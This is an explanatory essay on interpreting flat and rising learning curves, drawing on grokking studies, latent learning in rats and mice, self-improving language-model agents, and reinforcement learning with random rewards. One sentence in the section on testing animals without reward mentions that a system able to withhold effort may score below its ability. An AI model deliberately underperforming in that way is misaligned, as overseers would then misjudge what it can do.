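A flat curve is evidence of a fixed policy if four conditions hold. First, a better policy would score higher. This isn't true in self-play, where a program scores 50% against a copy of itself however much it learns, because the copy improves equally. Second, the feedback contains information about which choices were better. Third, a learner could find those choices in the time allowed. Fourth, the test has enough statistical power to detect the improvement a learner would make.

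A learner's curve can look flat because the test is too short for it to learn much about two similar levers. Suppose one lever pays out on 52% of pulls and the other on 48%. The tally player still follows the best possible rule, but after 100 pulls it has only about a 66% chance of choosing the better lever. Its expected reward has risen from 50% to 50.6%, less than a third of the way to the maximum of 52%. An observer would need about 100,000 such players to detect that rise reliably.

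An observer can check all four conditions together by running a positive control, a system already known to learn, with the same tasks, feedback and scoring. If the control's curve rises, the test was capable of showing learning, and the other system's flat curve is stronger evidence that it isn't learning. If the control also stays flat, the observer can conclude very little about either system. The control should be about as capable as the system being tested, since a strong system may be able to learn from feedback that a weak one can't use. With a language-model agent, the observer could instead put an obviously useful hint in the feedback, such as the name of the right database table, and see whether the score goes up.

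### Floor and ceiling effects

A system that answers 97 out of 100 questions correctly can gain three points at most. If the answer key is wrong on the remaining three, it can't gain any by answering them correctly. The usual check for a ceiling effect is to make the tasks harder. The tester can also switch to a measure that still has room for improvement, such as the number of steps or the time a solution takes, which is where Qin and colleagues' agents improved.

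Floor effects are harder to deal with, because a very low success rate makes improvement hard to detect and can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Suppose an agent wins 1% of its games and learns enough to win 2%. By the formula for sample size, the tester needs about 2,300 games at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the agent plays 16 training games a round at the 1% win rate and finds out only whether it won, there is an 85% chance that it loses all 16 and can't tell which attempts were better. The tester can check for a floor effect by offering an easier version of the task. If the agent improves there, the difficulty was holding it back, and its flat curve on the hard version wasn't evidence of a fixed policy.

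### Scores too coarse to register progress

Sometimes the system has headroom and gets better, but the score gives no credit for partial progress. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently, the success rates are:

| Chance of getting one step right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

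A system whose accuracy on single steps rises from 50% to 70% has learned a lot, but it would probably score zero both times on a test of ten tasks that each require many correct steps. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger language models came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that the jumps often disappeared under a smoother measure.

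The tester can give partial credit, or record the probability the system assigns to the right answer. The tester can also let the system try each task many times, since its chance of succeeding at least once may rise while its average reward stays flat.

### Delayed generalisation in neural networks

Neural networks can spend most of a training run on a plateau and then improve abruptly. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described an extreme case in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on tables of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Each network saw part of a table and had to fill in the rest. In one run on division, the network answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its score on the held-out questions barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. At step 50,000 both curves were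 flat, one near the top and one near the bottom, and an observer could easily have decided that the network had memorised its examples and would learn nothing more.

Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022) examined a plateau more closely in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Their networks saw a row of bits and had to determine whether an odd number of certain secret bits were 1. With 50 bits, three of them secret, there are 19,600 possible trios. Knowing two of the three leaves the score at 50%, because the third flips the answer half the time. The networks' scores stayed at chance for a long time and then shot up. Throughout the plateau, the updates gradually strengthened the network's response to the secret bits, but accuracy didn't rise until the response was strong enough to change the answers. From the scores alone, this looked the same as trying trios blindly until one worked.

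Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network did addition modulo 113. The network turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations. Knowing this, they could go back to saved checkpoints and test the rotation mechanism separately from the rest of the network. The network had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes the mechanism grew steadily, while the training and test curves barely moved. The test score jumped only afterwards, as the network lost the memorised answers.

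These internal measures show that learning can continue steadily while the curve is flat, but they are of limited use for predicting whether a plateau will end. Nanda and colleagues learned what to measure only by analysing a network that had already succeeded.

A plateau can also mean that learning has stopped. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. After the networks memorised the examples, their outputs kept growing until rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic wiped out the training signal. When the researchers changed the arithmetic to prevent this, the networks went on to generalise without weight decay. So if two networks have the same flat curve, one may still be learning while the other has stopped. Anyone with access to the training run can check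 whether the training signal is still reaching the weights.

Most of this work used small networks that saw the same examples thousands of times. *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Ziyue Li, Chenrui Fan and Tianyi Zhou, 2025) looked for delayed generalisation in a seven-billion-parameter language model that saw its training data only once. The paper found that it happened at different times for different groups of data. An average over all subjects could therefore rise smoothly while the model's progress in one subject was flat.

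### Gains cancelled by forgetting

An average can also stay flat because a system loses as much as it gains. Suppose an agent trains on three subjects in turn, and the tester examines it on all three after each stage:

| | Law | Finance | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| After law | 70 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| After finance | 25 | 70 | 25 | 40 |
| After biology | 25 | 25 | 70 | 40 |

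The average never moves, although the agent gains a lot at every stage. The full table exposes this. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses such a table to calculate backward transfer, the average change in each earlier subject between the end of its own stage and the end of training:

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{(f_1 - s_1) + (f_2 - s_2) + \dots + (f_{K-1} - s_{K-1})}{K-1}$$

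$s_k$ is the score on subject $k$ right after its own stage, $f_k$ is the score on that subject at the end of training, and $K$ is the number of stages. In the example, law and finance both fall from 70 to 25, so backward transfer is −45 points. A memoryless policy would have a backward transfer of about zero.

In a real case from the same paper, researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B on using software tools, then on financial questions, then on biology. With GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, performance on the financial questions rose by almost 40% during the finance stage. After the biology stage, it had fallen nearly to its starting level. A tester who measured finance performance only before and after the whole sequence would have seen almost no change. Only one of the methods compared finished with all three scores at or above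 their starting levels. It was a form of self-distillation in which the model's previous version acts as its teacher.

### Latent learning in rats

A system may also have learned something but have no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and it became one of the main disputes in their field after Hugh Blodgett published a maze experiment in 1929.

Blodgett put hungry rats through a maze with six choice points once a day and counted their entries into blind alleys. One group found food at the end every time, and its errors fell steadily. A second group found the box at the end empty for the first six days and got its food later in the home cage. On the seventh day, these rats still entered as many blind alleys as on the first. They found food at the end of that day's run, and almost immediately their errors fell to the level of the first group. A third group, which first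 found food on the third day, also improved sharply afterwards.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a longer maze and more rats. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. The third group's errors dropped on day 12, the first day the food could have had an effect, since the rats made day 11's errors before they reached it. The rats that had always found food had needed many days to make so few errors, so one rewarded run could hardly have taught the third group the whole maze. Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the maze's layout all along, building what he later called a cognitive map.

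Someone who watched only the first ten days could have tested whether the rats were learning by giving them a reason to perform, such as food. A rat with a fixed policy would have kept making the same errors after finding the food.

The unrewarded curves weren't perfectly flat, though. In Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on Tolman and Honzik's data, the rats that never found food improved slightly over the 17 days. Philip Jensen's *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) described Reynolds's repetition of Blodgett's experiment, in which the unrewarded rats visibly learned to avoid the blind alleys. Rats could learn this within fifteen minutes of exploring. Some of the supposedly hidden learning may therefore have been visible in behaviour, and a more powerful test might have detected it before the food arrived.

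By the time Jensen wrote, the argument had moved on to whether learning needs reward. Donald Thistlethwaite's 1951 review listed 76 references, and at least 30 more studies had followed. Tolman's opponents held that rewards strengthen habits, and two of them, Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale, explained the sudden drop without assuming that the rats had learned a map. They suggested that unrewarded rats develop a slightly stronger habit of taking the right path than of entering a blind alley. In their account, finding food makes the maze stimulate the rats' hunger, and this extra drive multiplies the strength of both habits. The difference between the habits, previously too small to have much effect, is then large enough to determine which way the rat turns.

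Jensen tested a third explanation, that rats grow tired of blind alleys because they get stuck in them. Rats explored a maze without food for six hours, while a control group spent the same time in a smaller maze. The explorers then did better when both groups had to find food in the larger maze. When new rats explored the maze with the blind alleys closed off, leaving only the correct path, they did no better than their controls. Jensen also found no benefit from exploring a version with no dead ends and no single correct path, and took this as evidence against a cognitive map.

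Those last two results are also flat, and the experiments may have been too small to detect a difference. The experiment with closed alleys had 21 rats in all. With ten or eleven in each group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. However, what rats do before the reward clearly matters. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an older experiment by Karn and Munn in which, during the unrewarded phase, some rats only got used to being confined, while others explored the maze for five days. This difference had a considerable effect on how they learned once there was a reward.

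Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, examined 48 introductory textbooks and objected that they still presented the experiments as unequivocal proof that learning needs no reinforcement, and Tolman's map as the only possible explanation. That objection seems fair, given how many rival accounts fit the data. But it still doesn't justify inferring a fixed policy from a flat curve. Meehl and MacCorquodale disagreed with Tolman about what changed in the rats, but their explanation also requires that something changed before the food appeared.

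### Testing animals without reward

Blodgett's rats showed what they knew when they were given food, and mice in a more recent experiment did something similar when their reward was taken away. Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, trained thirsty mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and not to lick after another. Every day they removed the tube for 20 to 40 trials and filmed whether the mice licked anyway.

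Between trials 1,500 and 2,000, the 14 mice looked as if they had hardly learned the difference between the tones:

| | Licked after the rewarded tone | Licked after the other tone |
|---|---|---|
| With the tube | 96% | 81% |
| Without the tube | 93% | 19% |

Once the tube came back, the mice again licked after both tones. Seven mice followed throughout reached expert level after an average of 1,765 trials when tested without the tube and 4,728 with it. In the first 500 trials, the mice couldn't tell the tones apart in either condition. So removing the tube wasn't enough to produce good results, and the later good results did reflect training.

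The presence of the tube might have tempted the mice to lick. To rule this out, the researchers trained other mice to press a lever, and kept the tube away until it was time to deliver water. Early in training, these mice pressed after the wrong tone on 80% of rewarded trials, but on only 38% of trials without reward. The researchers found similar differences in rats and in two ferrets.

Kurtenbach, Ort and colleagues (2022), in *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, questioned whether such a test reveals hidden knowledge. Sixty people learned by trial and error which of twelve unfamiliar shapes they should press a button for. Correct presses won money and wrong ones lost it. In blocks without feedback, people discriminated better, as the mice had. But they also pressed less overall, with correct presses falling by 8 percentage points and wrong ones by 15.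 In the best-fitting of several learning models, people used their knowledge in the same way throughout but had a weaker general urge to press when there was no feedback.

A change in that urge can affect the two kinds of press unequally. Suppose the chance of pressing is

$$P(\text{press}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v + b)}}$$

where $v$ is the learned value of the shape and $b$ is the general urge. If good shapes have $v = 1$, bad ones have $v = -1$ and the urge is 2, a person presses for 95% of good shapes and 73% of bad ones. If the urge drops to 0.5, the figures are 82% and 38%. The gap has doubled from 22 points to 44, although the person knows exactly what they knew before.

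This explanation fits the mice less well. If a weaker urge alone had reduced their wrong licks from 81% to 19%, the same formula predicts that correct licks would have fallen from 96% to about 57%, but they only fell to 93%. For the lever, it predicts 75%, but the actual figure was 87%. These are rough calculations from group averages, and the true curve may have another shape, but a general reluctance to respond doesn't seem to be the full explanation. Even if it were, a change in urge can't make an animal treat two tones differently unless it already values them differently. On either account, the mice had learned more than their rewarded trials suggested, and the dispute is over how much more.

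Taking away a reward can also change behaviour. Moore and Kuchibhotla note that well-trained rats on a runway speed up after an expected reward fails to appear. A tester who uses unrewarded trials should therefore also give them to an untrained control group. A system that can withhold effort may also score below its ability, so a flat score is weaker evidence about what it has learned if it has an incentive to do badly.

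### Agents that rewrite their own tools and notes

All of these problems can arise together in language-model agents that keep notes. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on such agents. The models' weights stayed frozen, and every game began with an empty context. Only a library of tools, strategies and notes that the agent wrote for itself carried over from one round to the next.

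In each round of the harder of two chess conditions, the agent played 16 training games against the chess program Stockfish at various strengths, and a stronger version of Stockfish rated each of its moves. The same model then studied the games and ratings and revised its library. It never saw the results of 12 held-out games against opponents of similar strength, or of 12 more against a stronger one. The opponents didn't change, and the score was the percentage of points won, with half a point for a draw. After 20 rounds, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had improved from 37.5% on the held-out games to an average of 73.3% over the last five checkpoints.

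The starting score comes from only 12 games, so chance must account for some of the spread. If we treat every game as a win or a loss, the rise of 36 points is about 2.4 standard errors. The rise also has a visible cause in the agent's repeated repairs to the chess engine it wrote. After one game reached the limit of 300 moves (counting each side's moves separately) and counted as a loss, the agent made the engine value draws more highly as the limit approached. In a later held-out game, this rule kept the game going until the opponent made a mistake, and the agent won.

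The researchers call the efficiency of such learning plasticity, and define it as the gain in score per unit of learning cost:

$$P = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}$$

$S_0$ and $S_T$ are the scores at the start and after round $T$. $C_T$ is the total cost, in thousands of dollars, of the model calls for training games and revisions through round $T$. Once an agent stops improving, its plasticity falls with each further round because the cost keeps growing. So for their main results, Singh and colleagues fit a smooth curve that can rise and level off, and measure plasticity up to the point where the curve has completed 90% of its rise.

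On average across chess, Go and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per thousand dollars and Claude Fable 5 only 57, although Fable reached the highest scores. GPT-5.6 Luna got a plasticity of zero, but the researchers assign zero whenever the fitted gain is below ten points, so Luna may have learned a little rather than followed a fixed policy.

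NetHack, a long dungeon adventure, produced some much flatter curves. The agents played ten new games a round for 40 rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 700 points over the first three checkpoints and about 730 over the last five, while Claude Opus 5.5 went from about 2,000 to about 6,000. Opus 5.5 served as a kind of positive control, showing that there was plenty of room to improve and that 40 rounds were enough for at least one agent to learn. But Opus 5.5 was far better from the start, and the agents had no expert to rate their moves as they did in chess, so Opus 4.8 may have been unable to use the feedback it got.

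The test may also have had too little statistical power to detect an improvement. NetHack scores vary widely between games, and at one checkpoint three of Opus 5.5's ten games supplied 69% of its points. If the standard deviation of Opus 4.8's scores were as large as their average, which is a guess, the 95% interval for its change would run from a fall of about 290 points to a rise of about 350, so the data would be consistent with an improvement of half its original score. Using new games each round adds to the uncertainty because some games are harder than others.

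The same model's results in other games make a fixed policy even less plausible. In chess, Opus 4.8 improved mainly in the easier condition, from 0% to 19%, which suggests that a floor effect had hidden some of its learning in the harder one. It improved substantially in Hex and got worse in Go. Even in NetHack, it had written five files of tools and 413 lines of instructions by round 10, though the tools accounted for only about 2% of its commands.

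### Missing, unused and insufficient notes

To see where learning broke down, Singh and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sort the agents' mistakes in the board games into three kinds. Either the library had nothing that dealt with the mistake, or it had a suitable note or tool that the agent didn't use, or the agent used it and went wrong anyway. They accepted a claim that the agent had used a note or tool only if the logs showed it.

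The agents that improved little often left their notes unused. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its library on about 98% of the moves for which something in it was relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 87%. GPT-5.6 Sol and three of the Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) ignored theirs on only 2% to 6%. These four made 0.16 mistakes per relevant move, against 0.38 for the others, and most of their mistakes happened while they were using their tools. But frequent use didn't guarantee a good score, since Opus 4.8 used its library as consistently as Fable 5 and won far fewer games.

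Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of change behind a flat curve. The share of its held-out chess mistakes that happened despite the use of a relevant note or tool rose from 6.5% in the first five rounds to 52% in the last five. Its overall rate of mistakes barely moved, from 0.42 to 0.41 per relevant move. The agent had come to rely much more on what it had saved, but this didn't help enough to reduce its mistakes. An observer who saw only the error rate could have wrongly concluded that the agent was following a fixed policy, though they would have been right that it hadn't improved.

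In Go, Opus 4.8 also changed how it handled individual moves without improving its results. The share of relevant moves on which it used its library successfully rose from around 60% to 93%, while its held-out score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%.

GPT-5.5 came closer to latent learning. From round 5 onwards, its notes and code contained rules against a pawn capture that loses a knight, and it kept adding more. But its program looked up moves in a prepared opening list before it checked the rules, and that list still included the capture. In round 20 the agent made the capture again and lost the game. Anyone reading its notes would have thought it had learned to avoid the mistake, but its games showed no sign of this. Running the rule check before the opening list would have shown whether the rules worked.

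The categories show when mistakes happened but not why. A mistake while using a tool could come from a bad tool or from bad use of a good one. Singh and colleagues suggest telling these apart by removing or replacing saved items, or by forcing the agent to use them.

They also acknowledge that their experiment didn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra computation. Between rounds, each model had up to 50 calls to study its games and write code. It might have used them to write a decent chess engine without seeing any results, in which case the curve would have risen without any learning from feedback. They propose giving a second copy of the agent the same budget for revising its library but no feedback.

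The researchers did isolate the effect for one move. GPT-5.6 Sol brought its queen out too early in a training game, Stockfish rated this a mistake, and the agent added it to a list of moves to avoid in that exact position. Two rounds later, the position came up in a held-out game, and the agent's engine moved a knight instead. When the researchers deleted the entry, the engine brought the queen out again.

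## Reading a rising curve: training with random rewards

In reinforcement learning, a tester would learn little from the no-feedback copy that Singh and colleagues proposed, because a copy without rewards gets no updates and its score stays the same. The tester can instead repeat the training with random rewards, assigned by coin toss regardless of the answer. If the score still rises, something other than information about right answers has raised it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on a language model for mathematics, and its score rose almost three quarters as much as it did with correct rewards.

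### Yoked animals

Animal researchers have long used a similar control. Suppose a rat presses a lever more often once presses produce food. It may have learned that pressing brings food, or the food may have made it livelier. To find out which, psychologists feed a second rat in another cage, called the yoked control, whenever the first rat earns a pellet, regardless of what the second rat does. If the first rat presses more than the second, the natural conclusion is that it learned the connection between pressing and food.

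Russell Church showed in 1964 that such a difference can appear even if no rat has learned anything. Imagine that every rat presses ten times an hour without food. Half the rats are excitable, and each pellet sets off half an extra press on average. The others are calm, and food doesn't affect their pressing. An excitable rat that controls the food presses 20 times an hour, because ten presses bring ten pellets, which set off five more presses, which bring five more pellets, and so on. If the experimenter pairs the rats at random, all four combinations are equally common:

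| First rat (controls the food) | Second rat (yoked) | First rat's presses | Second rat's presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitable | Excitable | 20 | 20 |
| Excitable | Calm | 20 | 10 |
| Calm | Excitable | 10 | 15 |
| Calm | Calm | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 15 | 13.75 |

The first rats press more on average because their presses control the food. Only then can an excitable rat's pressing bring food that excites it further. Testing more pairs doesn't remove the difference, because it is a difference in the long-run average.

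Two copies of a language model start out identical, so there are no individual differences between them at first. But they diverge as soon as training begins, so a copy rewarded according to another copy's answers might still have a version of this problem. Setting the rewards by coin toss avoids it, because no copy's behaviour affects them.

### Why random rewards still change a model

Shao and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each question, it works like this:

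1. The model writes several answers, for example 4 or 16.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the weights. Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

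As a formula, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{S_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average and $S_r$ is the standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The calculation uses nothing but the rewards, so a coin that happens to favour one answer produces the same numbers. The rewards cause no update only if they are all equal. With four coin tosses this happens one time in eight, so the model still gets updates from seven questions in eight.

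These updates average zero, because swapping heads and tails reverses every advantage and both sets of tosses are equally likely. But the individual updates don't cancel exactly. After 500 steps of equal length in independent random directions, the weights are typically about 22 step lengths from where they started, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

The average behaviour can change too. Suppose that a single weight $\theta$ determines how often a model writes its solutions as code, with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 2.2$ it writes code 90% of the time. A step up by 1 raises this to 96% and a step down by 1 lowers it to 77%, so the average after one random step falls to 86%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general formula for this effect. The effect depends on both the model and its training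 questions, and can raise or lower the average.

They also prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness. Suppose two training runs have the same starting weights, coin tosses and random word choices, but different answer keys. Because training doesn't use the key, both runs produce the same answers, updates and final weights, even if every answer in one of the keys is wrong.

Random rewards aren't a perfect match for correct ones, though. If a model gets only 2.5% of its answers right, about one in ten groups of four answers contains a right one, so correct rewards produce far fewer updates than coin tosses do. A tester could get a closer match by shuffling the correct rewards within each group, which would keep the number of rewards but break their link to particular answers. This would still give the model a little information, because only questions with both right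 and wrong answers would cause updates.

### The gains on Qwen models

Shao and colleagues' main subject was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before the extra training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. They trained it for 300 steps with several kinds of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
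|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

When Shao and colleagues rewarded answers at random with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, the score still rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, the score didn't change, as expected from the formula for the advantage.

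On the AIME 2024 competition problems, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards for anything other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points is little more than one of that test's 30 problems.

By contrast, random rewards left the scores of Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models roughly flat or lowered them, while correct rewards raised OLMo2's scores considerably. So a researcher who tests a new kind of reward only on Qwen might credit the reward with a gain that random rewards would also have produced. The risk is widespread. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in rewards, and 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen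 family.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing Python code in more of its solutions. Before the extra training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained Python code, although the model couldn't run code and had to make up the output. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, which is nearly half of the gain. The estimate is rough, because code may help more on some problems than on others.

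They also tested whether writing code caused the higher scores. They made the original model begin every solution with a statement that it would use Python, and its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any change to the weights. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training with random rewards that happens to increase the use of code could therefore raise or lower scores, depending on the model.

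Both curves rose, but the share of solutions with code changed differently. With correct rewards, it rose sharply, then gradually fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language, while with random rewards it rose throughout.

### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain why random updates favoured code instead of averaging out to zero. Clipping is meant to stop one batch of answers from changing a model too much. In their setup, once a token has become 20% more likely than it was when the model wrote the answer, the software stops pushing its probability up. A token that starts at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but one that starts at 85% never reaches it, because the limit would be 102%. Clipping therefore limits increases for rare tokens but not for common ones, which favours whatever the model already tends to do.

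In the original paper, Shao and colleagues hypothesized that clipping explained the gains from random rewards. When they switched clipping off, in three different ways, random rewards no longer led to reliable gains over 650 steps, although some runs still improved by chance. In the abstract they revised in February 2026, they present clipping as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with similar settings and found almost the opposite. Scores often rose without clipping, and clipping sometimes made them fall. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping couldn't provide a useful signal.

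That calculation is less decisive than it looks. Random pushes largely cancel out over time, but a small push that always goes the same way adds up. A steady push one seventeenth as large as the random ones would catch up with them after about 17², or 289, steps, and Shao and colleagues trained for 300. (Chen and colleagues give 17 as a minimum, and the correction from clipping may not always point the same way, so it could take much longer.)

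The runs without clipping are better evidence. In one set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, no token reached the clipping limit, yet 5 of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four answers gained more than ten points. So a gain doesn't require clipping, though clipping may make one more likely in some settings.

### Test questions in the training data

A model's score can also rise because the test was in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, and some of those pages contain well-known test problems with their solutions. If a model has stored an answer but doesn't always produce it, any change that makes it recall the answer more often will raise its score without making it better at mathematics.

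In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and it correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test from May 2025, released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any of the problems. These results are hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included much of MATH-500.

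Contamination makes it possible for a model to gain from recall, but it doesn't show that recall caused the gain. So Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with random numbers, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those. Correct rewards raised its score steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

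However, the new problems were also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They required long chains of exact calculation but no interpretation of a written problem, so setting the problem out as code may have helped less. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have made a cleaner comparison. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which memorised answers alone can't explain, but that it stopped writing code when the same problems were given a different story. It may have remembered methods for familiar-looking problems as well as particular answers.

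*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for the memorised answers, and argues that random or wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of what the paper is trying to show, because a model that had really improved would also get some questions right for the first time.

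Part of the rise may come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse when questions came in the official chat format, which its earlier training hadn't used. Much of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it got without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers with official or standardised results, and they list *Spurious Rewards* among those with a discrepancy. Shao and colleagues had themselves noticed that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt could raise the starting score considerably. A tester can reduce this problem by trying several ordinary prompts on the starting model and measuring any gain from the best result.

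### Whether stronger models benefit more

Chen and colleagues think the strength of the model matters most. Shao and colleagues had already rejected a simple version of this idea, which is that most of a strong model's answers are right, so most of the answers the coin rewards are right. They rejected it because most of the answers the coin penalises are then right too.

Chen and colleagues instead calculate how much of the push towards right answers is lost when random rewards replace correct ones. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right, the average loss, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

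$$\frac{n\,(G - n)}{G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, this loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are. They argue that strong models lose less and are therefore more likely to improve.

But the formula also gives the total push that correct rewards would have provided, and random rewards lose all of it on average. This loss is small for a strong model only because correct rewards would have had little left to correct, and it is just as small for a weak model with two right answers out of 16. The small loss may help to explain why a strong model's scores fluctuate less, as Chen and colleagues observed, but not why they would rise.

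Their experiments provide better support. They took a Llama model already trained on a stronger model's answers and trained it with random rewards and no clipping. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training became unstable around step 150 and the score dropped sharply. The same model also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of the main Qwen model, gained much less, although it was probably contaminated too.

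So contamination doesn't guarantee a gain, and random rewards can also work on models other than Qwen's maths models. The Llama result doesn't show that gains are possible without contamination, though. Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base and teacher models both showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

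### Random rewards at different stages of training

The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints from throughout the training of its OLMo models, so Mao and colleagues could try random rewards on the same model at different points in its training. They used a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. It was pre-trained on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, and then trained for a shorter stage, called mid-training, on selected material that included school mathematics problems.

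The researchers generated their own arithmetic word problems, held out 200 of them as a test, and trained each checkpoint for 500 steps. These are three of the results:

| Checkpoint | Starting score | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

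The model couldn't have memorised the answers to newly generated problems, so leaked answers can't explain the 26.8-point gain. But it had been trained on similar problems during mid-training. The gain was also the largest among twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average effect of random rewards at the other checkpoints went as low as a loss of 11.8 points, and only three of the twelve gained more than ten points.

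Checkpoints with equal scores could respond very differently to training. The model scored 3.5% after both 462 billion and 839 billion tokens, but training with correct rewards then brought the earlier checkpoint to an average of 5% and the later one to 31%.

Mao and colleagues then tested whether the difference came from the answers that each checkpoint wrote or from the checkpoint itself. They took the checkpoint from the end of pre-training and the one from early mid-training, had each write a set of answers, and trained both on each set. The two learners got exactly the same answers and the same coin tosses. There were 16 runs of each combination:

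| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

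Chen and colleagues' account depends on how many right and wrong answers the coin happens to reward. Those numbers were the same for both learners, so they can't explain why the learners diverged.

The averages are uncertain, though. Only one of the six comparisons the researchers planned in advance was significant after correction. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, up or down, when both checkpoints learned from the pre-training checkpoint's answers, but not that the mid-training checkpoint improved more often.

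The scoring also affected the results. The pre-training checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the invented one. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the checkpoint's starting score was 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and training lowered it.

### Training on questions without content

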